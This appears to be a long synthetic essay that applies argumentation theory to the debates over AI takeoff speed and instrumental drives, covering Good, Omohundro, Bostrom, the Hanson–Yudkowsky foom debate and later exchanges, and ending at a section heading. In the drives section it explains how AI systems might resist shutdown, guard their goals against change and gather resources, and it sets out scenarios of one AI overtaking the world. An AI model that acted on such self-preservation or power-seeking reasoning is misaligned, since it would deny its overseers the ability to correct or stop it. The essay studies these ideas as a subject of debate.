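# How Rules of Argument Have Helped and Hindered the Debates over AI Takeoff and AI Drives

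## The two disputes, and how to judge whether a debate is productive

AI takeoff is the passage from artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Since 2008, researchers have argued in public about how fast that passage would be, and about whether AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather power. When these two disputes began, nobody had built a machine of the relevant kind, so both sides had only arguments to rely on. Some exchanges made progress, while others repeated the same arguments for years. Argumentation theory, the study of how people should and do reason with one another, provides terms for describing the difference. Eight episodes between 2008 and 2026 left enough of a written record to apply them.

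### Good and the question of speed

The takeoff question goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" as soon as a machine could design a better one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that people still quote. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that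 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit that condition, though Gizmodo prints it.

The argument doesn't specify how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first takes a year and every redesign brings the same gain. If each takes half as long as the one before, any number of them can be finished within two years, but if each takes twice as long, the tenth alone takes more than five centuries. Good's passage gives no reason to prefer either schedule, and most of the later dispute is about which is closer to the truth. There, a "fast" takeoff usually means days to months, and a "slow" or "gradual" one means years or decades.

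The web essay *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, which maps the debate as a network of supporting and attacking arguments, identifies the same obstacle. The philosopher David Chalmers had restated Good's reasoning as a series of premises. The most contested is the "amplification premise", that machines smarter than people would go on to produce machines far smarter still. Once all the objections are mapped, it is equally consistent to accept the premise and reject every objection, or to accept the objections and reject the premise. Chalmers answers the worry about diminishing returns by arguing that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design it. A critic can reply that each step gets harder as the system gets more complex, which makes both positions consistent again. Choosing between them requires finding out whether returns diminish, which a neater map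 of the arguments cannot show.

The answer matters because developers can now repair a model after users find a way round its safeguards, but in a fast takeoff, as the textbook chapter *Takeoff* points out, they might have to get the safeguards right beforehand. The question is still debated. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, November 2026) starts with Good's passage, then discusses an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic recently made as much progress in one year as would previously have taken two. Salvaggio doubts that gains on tasks a computer can mark will carry over to the rest of research, and asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to.

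### Omohundro, Bostrom and the question of drives

The second dispute began with a short conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with harmless goals could still do harm. A goal-seeking system would tend to study and improve itself, make its goals explicit, and come to act like a rational economic agent. It would also guard those goals against modification, protect itself from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro expected these "drives" in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

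The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. He then argued that an agent with a goal some way in the future has a reason to stay in existence, even if it places no value on survival itself, because if it still exists later, it can act to make success more likely. It has similar reasons to keep its present goals, become smarter, improve its technology and acquire resources. These means help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

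Bostrom qualified the instrumental convergence thesis more than people in later debates tended to remember. Software that can copy itself may care little whether any one copy survives. An agent may rewrite its own goals so that partners will trust it to keep a bargain. A superintelligence would acquire resources without limit if it had no rivals and could expand easily, but an agent without such technology may find that more resources are not worth the effort. One AI system that accepts shutdown therefore does not refute the thesis, and the prediction that every AI system will resist shutdown goes further than Bostrom did.

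Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to. The word remained in use anyway, and an instrumental drive means a tendency that instrumental convergence predicts, such as avoiding shutdown. More recently, Sharadin argued in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

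### What kind of conversation it is

People argue for different purposes, and a step that serves one purpose can defeat another. Argumentation theorists call these steps dialogue moves, which include assertions, questions, concessions, definitions, withdrawals and offers to bet. Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* sets out a typology of dialogues that he developed with Erik Krabbe in 1995. Five of the types matter most here.

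| Type | What sets it off | What the dialogue is for |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Opinions conflict | To resolve the issue, or at least clarify it |
| Inquiry | Somebody needs proof | To prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Negotiation | Interests conflict | To reach a settlement both sides can live with |
| Deliberation | A practical choice is due | To decide together what to do |
| Quarrel | A personal conflict | To bring the deeper grievance into the open |

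The types differ in how much proof they require. An inquiry requires the most, because its participants want conclusions they will never have to take back. In persuasion, each side defends a thesis and must retract any statement the other side shows to be false. Deliberation starts with a question instead of a thesis, so nobody has a burden of proof at the outset, and the group may reasonably choose a proposal that is only slightly better than the alternatives.

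Conversations can shift from one type to another, sometimes usefully. In Walton's example, two people deciding how to hang a picture stop to negotiate over who fetches the hammer, and the negotiation helps the decision along. When pay talks between a union and management turn into mutual insult, the quarrel blocks the bargaining and may end in a strike. In the AI disputes, the shift most likely to cause trouble is easier to miss. It is between an inquiry into how fast takeoff will be, which requires evidence, and a deliberation about what to do in case it is fast, which requires a decision. A sceptic who rejects all precautions until somebody proves that takeoff will be fast is applying the standard of an inquiry to a deliberation. A worried researcher who treats the prudence of preparing as a reason to think a fast takeoff probable makes the opposite mistake.

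### The stages and rules of a critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst worked out the most detailed model of one type, the persuasion dialogue that tries to resolve a difference of opinion by reasons. They called it a critical discussion, and it has four stages. Van Eemeren and Garssen, in *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, describe them:

1. In the confrontation stage the parties make clear what they disagree about.
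2. In the opening stage they establish who must defend what, and which facts and procedures both accept.
3. In the argumentation stage one party defends the standpoint and the other puts critical questions.
4. In the concluding stage they decide whether the defence succeeded. The difference is resolved only if the defender gives up the standpoint or the doubter gives up the doubt.

The opening stage is the easiest one to leave implicit. Two people can argue about takeoff for weeks before finding out that they never agreed on what evidence would be relevant.

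Ten rules govern the discussion, and four of them matter most in the AI cases. The first is the burden of proof, which requires anyone who advances a standpoint to give reasons for it when challenged. Saying "War is under all circumstances wrong, you can prove me wrong" breaks this rule by shifting the burden to the other side, and so does presenting a disputed claim as something everybody knows. The rule on starting points forbids a party to present a premise as common ground when it is not, or to deny common ground that exists. The usage rule requires clear language and forbids deliberately misreading the other side's words. Under the concluding rule, a party whose defence of a standpoint has failed must give it up, and a doubter must stop doubting a standpoint that the other party has defended conclusively. This rule also forbids concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved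 it. That matters for forecasts, which can seldom be proved. For example, a failure to show that takeoff will be fast does not establish that it will be slow.

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford dispute that each claim needs its own burden of proof. They argue that a speaker who ignores a challenge risks failing to persuade but has no real duty to answer. Walton concedes that they have a point when only two people are talking. But the requirement is useful when there is an audience, because onlookers can compare the two sides only if each answers the other's challenges, and nearly all of the AI exchanges had an audience.

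The rules apply to what people have said, whatever they privately believe. A commitment is a claim that a speaker has put forward or conceded and can be held to until they withdraw it. Other commitments are unstated but follow from the speaker's general view. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, places these on the "dark side" of the speaker's position. A critic can bring them into the open by asking whether the speaker is committed to them. For example, somebody who predicts an intelligence explosion presumably holds some view about what the year before it would look like, and a critic who gets them to state that view can check it well before the explosion itself.

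Equivocation, the use of one word in two senses so that an argument seems valid, is the most common breach of the usage rule in these debates. The chapter *Takeoff* separates the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, meaning whether progress follows a predictable curve or jumps away from it, and notes that writers often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably. Someone who confuses the two can argue that because sudden jumps have been rare in the history of technology, takeoff will probably not be discontinuous, and so will probably not be fast. The last step does not follow, since a smooth curve can be very steep. "Slow" can also mislead. Paul Christiano, who later gave slow takeoff a measurable definition, likened it to the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A change that once took a century would then take between one and ten years, which many people would call fast.

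A crux is a question whose answer would change a party's mind about the main dispute. For takeoff, a plausible crux is whether each improvement in AI makes the next easier or harder to find. Many interesting questions are not cruxes for anyone, and debaters can spend all their time on them.

### Disagreements that argument may not reach

All of this assumes that the parties have enough in common to argue. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (2005, first published in 1985) considers what happens when they do not. In a normal exchange, people share many beliefs and a procedure for settling differences. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, and if the record book fails to convince one of them, there is no point in going on. In a deep disagreement, the parties differ over the "framework propositions" that determine what counts as a reason.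 Fogelin's sign of a deep disagreement is that it persists after both sides have corrected every ordinary error and agreed on the facts; heat and stubbornness do not make a disagreement deep. Fogelin concluded that in such cases the conditions for arguing do not exist and no rational procedure will resolve the dispute.

Richard Feldman disagreed. Henderson (2020) reports in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* that Feldman thought people can assess framework propositions on the evidence like any others, and that both sides should suspend judgment where the evidence is balanced. That would end their disagreement but leave the issue open. Henderson replies that agreeing to have no opinion is a weak form of resolution, and that the harder problem in Fogelin's paper is how people build common ground when they lack it. The reply has some force for AI, because even if two researchers suspend judgment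 about takeoff and stop contradicting each other, a government still has to decide whether to prepare for a fast one.

Fogelin did not think deep disagreements were common, though it is tempting to call any long dispute deep. The label can give people an excuse not to try to resolve it. A useful check is whether the parties have some source or procedure, like a record book, whose answer both would accept. If they have never looked for one, it is too early to say that argument has failed.

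### Four tests

Disputes about the future are hard to resolve fully in van Eemeren and Grootendorst's sense. It is more reasonable to ask whether a debate made progress on its question, which readers can judge by applying four tests to the public record.

1. Did the two sides accept a common definition of the thing in dispute?
2. Did they name an observation that both agreed would count for or against a position? Doing so is what it means to operationalise a claim.
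3. Did anyone change their mind, or withdraw a claim, on the record?
4. Did later research grow out of the debate, and did opponents use it? Using means building on the work or adopting its terms and measurements; citing it in order to dismiss it is not enough.

The first two tests check for the groundwork that belongs in an opening stage, and the third checks for the concluding stage. The fourth has no counterpart in the model, which ends when the speakers stop. Scientific disputes often continue in other people's work, so it seems wrong to leave that work out. A debate can pass any of these tests by accident. For example, people sometimes agree on a definition because it is too weak to matter, or drop a claim because they are tired.

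An invented exchange shows how the tests apply. Ines tells Karl that takeoff will be fast because AI will soon do AI research. Karl answers that technologies almost never jump, and that takeoff will be slow until Ines proves otherwise. Ines says Karl only thinks so because he has a laboratory to fund. So far they have passed none of the tests. Karl has treated the lack of proof for a fast takeoff as proof of a slow one, and has used evidence about jumps against a claim about speed. Ines has started a quarrel by attacking Karl's motives.

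Then Karl asks what "fast" means. Ines proposes less than a year between the first AI that matches the best human AI researchers and the first that outperforms a whole laboratory of them. Karl accepts this and withdraws the remark about jumps, since steady progress could cover that distance in a year if it were fast enough. They agree that the crux is whether each doubling in the efficiency of AI software arrives sooner than the last once AI does most of the work. They still disagree about takeoff when they part, but three doublings in a row that each took longer than the last would count against Ines, and three that each took less time would count against Karl.

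They pass the first two tests. They partly pass the third, because Karl gave up an argument but neither gave up a conclusion. Nobody can judge the fourth for years; passing it would take something like a sceptic using Ines's definition in their own forecast. The dispute is unresolved by the strict standard of a critical discussion, but each now knows what to watch for and what it would mean.

### Limits of the method

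Nobody has run one of these debates twice, once with agreed definitions and once without. If the exchanges that began with a definition went better, the definition may have helped, or the parties may have agreed on one because their question was easier or because they already trusted each other. Debaters in 2008 also had no capable general systems to observe, while those in 2026 have many, so a later debate can look better conducted only because more evidence was available. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations cleanly. At most, a case can show that somebody asked for a definition and the next reply addressed a different claim from the previous one.

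The models are also ideals that real conversations fit loosely, but researchers can still code conversations against them. Walton describes a study by Giulia Lamiani and colleagues of 30 consultations between haemophilia patients and their doctors. The study found at least one deliberation in 80 per cent of the consultations and identified places where the opening or closing stage was missing. This is good evidence that the categories correspond to something real, but it doesn't show whether patients whose consultations had every stage made better decisions.

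The tests also apply mainly to the speakers, though the people whose views might change may be in the audience. In a debate, in Walton's sense, each participant's real aim is to persuade a third party, and *Argumentation and communicative practices* makes the related point that arguers who mainly want to impress an audience must still appear reasonable. Two researchers can repeat their positions for a decade while the students, funders and officials who read them quietly come to favor one side. Speakers can also influence those readers through evidential preemption, which means telling them in advance what opponents will say so that it counts for less when they say it. An exchange that fails the third test may therefore have changed many minds, but there will be no record of this unless somebody surveyed the audience before and after.

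## Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 to 2013: what counts as evidence about an unprecedented event

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared the blog Overcoming Bias, argued for about a month over whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson was an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked on self-improving AI at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the same question. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects all of this in more than 700 pages. "Foom" was their word for a jump, within weeks or even hours, to an AI far smarter than anything else.

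In "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed seven points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly, and that long historical trends are suggestive but not strongly so. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10.

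Hanson himself expected the whole world economy to speed up until it doubled in between a week and a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project would take off alone.

### Hanson's case

Hanson argued from the record of growth. Over the long run, growth has been fairly steady, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. From these he inferred that another jump was likely within a century or so and would take a few years at most.

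Hanson used the same record to consider who would gain from AI. Humans left chimpanzees behind entirely because useful genes do not cross between species. The gap between leaders and followers was much smaller with farming and industry, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily as people copied one another. A new kind of AI would produce a lone winner only if something stopped its innovations from spreading, and he repeatedly asked what would stop them.

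Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was years ahead of everyone else and was improving the tools it worked with, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. In Hanson's view, this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. He thought the same was true of AI. In "Wrapping Up" he imagined twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling a system's power. Together they would make the system about a million times more powerful, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

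### Yudkowsky's case

In "The Weak Inside View" Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems by how much the forecaster understands. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they know how every part behaves. Reasoning this way, from a model of the case at hand, is called taking the inside view. When a problem resembles many earlier ones, such as how long a project will take, forecasters do better to take the outside view and look up how the earlier ones went, since people who reason from their own plans tend to be too optimistic. But Yudkowsky argued that when the underlying causes change, past cases mislead, and people end up arguing about which of them are similar. He thought the best remaining method was a "weak" inside view, in which the forecaster pictures the causes and draws only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favors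 one answer.

Yudkowsky expected one cause to change, the process that makes the improvements. Natural selection produces better animals, but the animals seldom alter natural selection. Scientists produce better technology with brains that have the same parts as those of the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would use each improvement to help find the next. Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total paid out grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, the rate of growth depends on the amount already built up, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so the total grows exponentially, *y* = e^(*mt*).

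Computing power already grew exponentially with human researchers, so Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the researchers ran on the computers they designed. If computing power ordinarily follows *y* = e^*t*, it grows at the rate e^*t*. He replaced clock time in that rate with computing power, giving d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* depends on the starting point, and it reaches infinity in a finite time. This substitution is crude. A more cautious version, in which the researchers think *y* times as fast, gives d*y*/d*t* = *y*², but this also reaches infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky expected computing power to follow a curve of this shape for as long as progress would otherwise have stayed exponential, but not to become infinite.

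All this assumes that improvements do not get much harder to find. For evidence, Yudkowsky turned to the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same anatomy. Evolution produced the difference in roughly five million years. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, he argued, human brains would have needed to be a thousand times larger or to undergo vastly more selection. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. The evidence does seem thin given how much the argument depends on it, because it comes from a single jump and concerns returns up to the human level, while the dispute is about returns above that level. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if returns happened to fall off at exactly the human level.

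Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. Growth could speed up yet stay slow enough for people to follow only if diminishing returns were exactly the right strength, a condition he called a keyhole. Hanson answered in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" with an imaginary start-up that surveys many models of demand and finds that nearly all give either slow growth or billions in profit. He argued that even if half the models predict explosive growth, very few real million-dollar investments have paid billions. Yudkowsky pointed out that Microsoft and Google exist. That was true, but Hanson had denied only that being able to write down a model of an explosion makes one likely.

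### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson disliked the choice between outside and inside views. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", posted on 19 November, he proposed that everybody reasons with abstractions, which keep some details and drop others. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, and its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall, but neither set of features is deeper than the other. On this account, the only question about AI is which abstractions suit the purpose, and Hanson suggested those that economists use to study innovation and growth.

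Yudkowsky commented that nothing in history was similar to self-improving AI and that only causal modelling would do. Hanson had written the post to answer that claim, and asked whether he had completely failed to communicate. The next day Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied that abstractions are never neutral. Somebody may predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because of what it does to nerves and muscles. The second kind of prediction could be made about a poison nobody had ever drunk. He thought that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading came very close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. He ended by asking whether Hanson really wanted to go with "things that do sudden growth speedups". One reader called this unnecessarily belligerent.

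Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's own scenario was a sudden speed-up in a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends on its knowledge, and that growth economists had spent decades testing ideas about such systems. This was a causal reason for the grouping, which Yudkowsky had asked for. The thread under *Whence Your Abstractions?* ends without a reply from him.

### The prediction Yudkowsky did not want

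Hanson had already tried to derive a testable prediction from Yudkowsky's theory. In June 2008 Yudkowsky had written that a few innovations, such as sex and science, change the process of improvement itself and start a new epoch, while most do not. Hanson inferred that the largest jumps in growth should then coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He checked this against five dramatic events in the fossil record, between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, and found that perhaps two fitted. Farming also fitted badly, because few early farmers could write and what they wrote did not help them grow crops.

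Yudkowsky said that he had not thought to derive such a prediction, and he praised the attempt, but he did not accept the test. He argued that better design need not produce more animals or more people. For example, if wolves hunted 20 per cent better but burned 10 per cent more energy, there would be fewer wolves, because the supply of rabbits is limited. He said that he used his theory only for easy qualitative questions, such as whether growth would fall in the narrow range that permits a smooth takeoff. Hanson replied that if these ideas could not be connected to the historical record, he hoped they could be connected to some other data.

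This exchange shows better than any other where they were stuck. The wolf example is a fair objection to Hanson's measure, but Yudkowsky then needed to offer another, and neither of them could look up the one he mentioned, which was how quickly new adaptations replace old ones.

### Restating the other side

When Yudkowsky kept laying groundwork for his argument, Hanson wrote the argument out for him. "AI Go Foom" sets it out in three short paragraphs: a machine can rewrite all of itself, so it improves faster than a brain can, and whatever grows faster eventually wins. Hanson then asked whether this was close enough to be worth answering. This was useful because an opponent who accepts a summary can hardly complain later that the reply missed the point. Yudkowsky offered a different formulation instead of accepting or correcting Hanson's, apologised twice for being rushed and promised a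 post. In December he said that Hanson's version was one of several routes he had in mind, though a major one.

On 3 December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky described a world of many specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills, so that the whole economy takes off together. He warned that he might be attacking a straw man. Three days later, Hanson quoted the description and defended the scenario.

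This was also the most productive stretch of the debate, because each man made a claim about AI that readers could check without waiting for a takeoff. On 23 November Hanson had asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to others, which he called the key point. Yudkowsky now answered that AI programs differed so much internally that what one had learned was useless to another. Even two copies of the same program, he argued, would develop their ideas about an apple in what amounted to different languages, so improvements would not spread. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a great variety of forms and then settle on a standard, as cars did, and that standards make sharing easy.

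### Who had to prove what

Hanson and Yudkowsky each placed the burden of proof on the other. Hanson did so openly in "Setting the Stage", writing that it was up to Yudkowsky to show how abstractions he had devised himself led to such an unusual conclusion. "Test Near, Apply Far" gave the rule behind this demand, which was that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them where data are plentiful before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky, for his part, argued that AIs did not share knowledge with each other in 2008, so anyone who expected that to change had to make the case.

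Yudkowsky's best reply to Hanson's rule came in "Underconstrained Abstractions", which argued that past data usually fit several theories that make different predictions about the future. The record of faster computer chips is equally consistent with progress driven by time, by rising investment or by researchers' thinking, and these theories give different forecasts once the researchers are machines. He asked Hanson whether progress would have kept to the same timetable if the computers of 1970 could have run human-level researchers. Hanson pointed to his own paper on growth with machine workers. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it made workers cheaper but never faster. He also asked how many new assumptions a model could add before it stopped counting as vetted.

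Hanson never gave a number, and it is hard to see how he could have. At the end of the thread, he did grant that a model might reasonably treat researchers' speed differently from the amount of their labour. This was a real concession on the point that mattered most to Yudkowsky, but neither man built on it. Four days later, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky complained again that a ban on unvetted ideas left him with nothing to talk about, since his whole argument concerned minds unlike any economists had studied.

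Hanson's last major statement, "What Core Argument?", returned to the burden of proof. He estimated that foom meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, and he saw no reason to accept the origins of life and of human minds as the right comparisons. Late in the debate, Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why" listed his positions without justifying them, including that intelligence is about architecture and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. The list would have been more useful in the first week.

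Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on how much testing a theory needs before anyone may apply it to something new, and that disagreement took up much of the debate. But they did share some standards of evidence. Both appealed to evolution, the history of technology and the state of AI research. Hanson did not treat the outside view as a law, since he gave a probability of a quarter to a half that his own series of growth jumps would not continue as before. They also disagreed about ordinary facts, such as whether AI programs could share what they learned, and their difference over method did not prevent anyone from checking those.

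### Why Aumann's theorem did not help

Both men thought they should not be able to go on disagreeing. *Whence Your Abstractions?* describes them as two people who know that disagreement "is not allowed". The idea comes from a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people begin with the same probabilities for everything, known as a common prior, then learn different things and update by Bayes' rule. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, then the two figures must be equal.

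In the proof, each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells. The person knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. There is a smallest set of states that contains the true state and consists of whole cells for both people. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability is *p*, then it is *p* in each of that person's cells within the set, and so *p* for the whole set. By the same reasoning, the second person's probability, *q*, is also the probability for the whole set. Since they share a prior, *p* = *q*.

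For example, suppose two doctors both start at 50 per cent for a diagnosis. One runs a test, gets a result that favours the diagnosis by four to one, and announces 80 per cent. The other runs an independent test, gets a result that counts against it by four to one, and announces 20 per cent. Each can work out the other's result from the announced figure alone, so both return to 50 per cent.

That works only if each doctor trusts the other to have read the test correctly, a condition Yudkowsky discussed in "The Mechanics of Disagreement". He and Hanson lacked that trust on this subject. In a comment on "AI Go Foom", Yudkowsky had written that they saw the problem from such different angles that each found the other's error more obvious than the other's rationality. Their dispute over abstractions was also largely about how to derive probabilities from history, a step the theorem skips by assuming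 that both people start with the same prior.

Neither man could infer the other's reasons from the number he gave. Yudkowsky described tiring himself out on a walk by asking why he held his view of how much AI depends on large insights. If he had to work that hard to find his own reasons, Hanson had little chance of inferring them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an estimate they agreed on would have been right.

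### Jane Street and the 2013 report

At Jane Street in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued less about method and more about what AI needs. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated existing programs from human-level AI. Hanson stressed accumulated knowledge. He said that if some people with improved brains lived by themselves in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has a vast stock of culture to draw on. He wrote afterwards that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously.

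The audience voted before and after the debate. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky led narrowly in the first vote and the second was nearly tied. Hanson gave the result little weight, since people with unusual views often gain votes at such events.

Yudkowsky's report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", came closer to common rules of argument than anything in the blog posts. It is about the return an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down possible curves for those returns and say which ones it thought history had ruled out. This would have let Hanson's growth data and the chimpanzee evidence bear on the same quantity. The report came out more than four years after the two had tired of the argument.

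### Grading the predictions

In 2023 a reader searched the book for claims that fifteen years of AI research could settle, and judged them by asking which side's believers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common-sense facts, help to produce AI? | No | It was promising | Yudkowsky |
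| Which would come first, AI software or computer emulations of human brains? | AI software | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, though both were very unsure |
| Could AI systems share what they learn? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, once designs became standard | Hanson |
| Would improved methods spread between projects? | They would mostly stay put | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms, by far | Hardware matters a great deal | Hanson |
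| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | A good design can skip much of it | Yes | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Depends on the reading |

The reader gave Hanson a slight lead overall, but allowed that a different weighting could make it a tie or a clear win. The verdict on computing power is well supported, because Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of 2008, or possibly of 1996, and the systems that transformed the field in the following decade needed vastly more computing power.

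Others objected to several of the verdicts. One disputed the verdict on sharing, pointing out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and reuse surprisingly little, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Researchers can merge two models by averaging their internal numbers, but usually only if the models started from the same point. Another disputed the verdict on computing power, arguing that recent research papers sent back to 2008 would have helped people then more than modern chips would. A third thought the grading too kind to Hanson overall, because someone who admired Cyc and expected engineers to supply knowledge by hand would not have predicted that a simple network could learn so much from raw text.

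The evidence on whether AI needs accumulated human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson called it weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could do without such knowledge. Language models, which are far more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written. That looks more like what Hanson described, although nobody had to enter the knowledge fact by fact.

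Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. In a written exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn in September 2021, he said that deep learning had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He concluded that reality can be more extreme than his arguments require. That is fair as a description of how much the systems could do, but it leaves out that they came to do it largely by using more hardware. He has also said that in the debate he expected a complex design to work across many fields, while Hanson expected each field to need separate training. The language model GPT-3, he said, turned out both simpler and more general than he had argued. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a part of the brain for it. The reader who did the grading could not find that remark in the book, but did find Yudkowsky claiming that an AI able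 to replace a human in biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs.

All these verdicts concern side questions. They date from 2023, before AI was doing much of AI research, and they don't settle whether a self-improving system would become far more capable than the rest.

### Hanson and Shapira, 2024

Hanson debated the question again in 2024 with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and thinks that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Shapira read nearly everything Hanson had written on the subject and rehearsed by arguing Hanson's side. Some call this exercise an ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to state an opposing view so well that its holders would take them for one of their own. He admitted that the rehearsal did not fully prepare him for Hanson's answers. Some listeners complained that the debate was more of an interview, but Shapira spent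 much of the two hours finding out what Hanson's beliefs rested on, which had taken weeks in the 2008 debate.

Hanson now said that human-level AI might be a century away, based on extrapolating how fast machines take over people's jobs. He still expected a later jump in growth, with the economy doubling about every two months instead of about every fifteen years, as it does now. He put the risk of doom below 1 per cent because he thought it required about seven separate things to go wrong. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the probability of all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent.

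Shapira replied that the assumptions are not independent. If one AI has improved enormously and has goals that conflict with ours, monitoring has probably already failed. This dependence can greatly change the result. If the first two assumptions each have an even chance, and each of the other five is 90 per cent likely once those two hold, the chance that all seven hold is about 15 per cent. Hanson's method therefore needs a separate argument that the assumptions are independent.

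Shapira identified two cruxes. The first was whether a single mind can become vastly better than people at achieving goals of any kind. Hanson doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that a designer can increase, and credited human success mainly to culture, the ability to copy and pass on what others have worked out. Shapira objected that an ape which copied physicists perfectly would still not discover relativity. The second crux was whether economic data would give warning in time. Hanson wanted to wait until automation visibly sped up, and thought people could do little about the problem before then. Shapira compared this to tigers watching the first factories go up and finding it much too late to adapt by the time the figures were clear.

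Shapira drew up the list of cruxes himself after spending five hours going back over the recording, so Hanson might not describe the disagreement the same way. According to the list, Hanson was looking at jobs, while Shapira was looking at how many kinds of task AI could do and how well. Shapira said he would worry less if the gap between AI and human intelligence turned out to be much wider than it seemed, say fifty years or more. If AI gained new abilities quickly for a few years but replaced few workers, each would therefore become more confident in his own view.

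## Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ngo, 2018 to 2021: definitions and bets

Hanson and Shapira disagreed about whether economic figures would give warning in time. The best-known definition in the takeoff debate relies on the same figures. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed it in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Under this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

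In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky defended his forecasts in long text chats, first with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, and then with Christiano. Ngo wanted to know what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted, and Christiano wanted to make a bet with him. Yudkowsky's institute published the logs.

### What counts as slow

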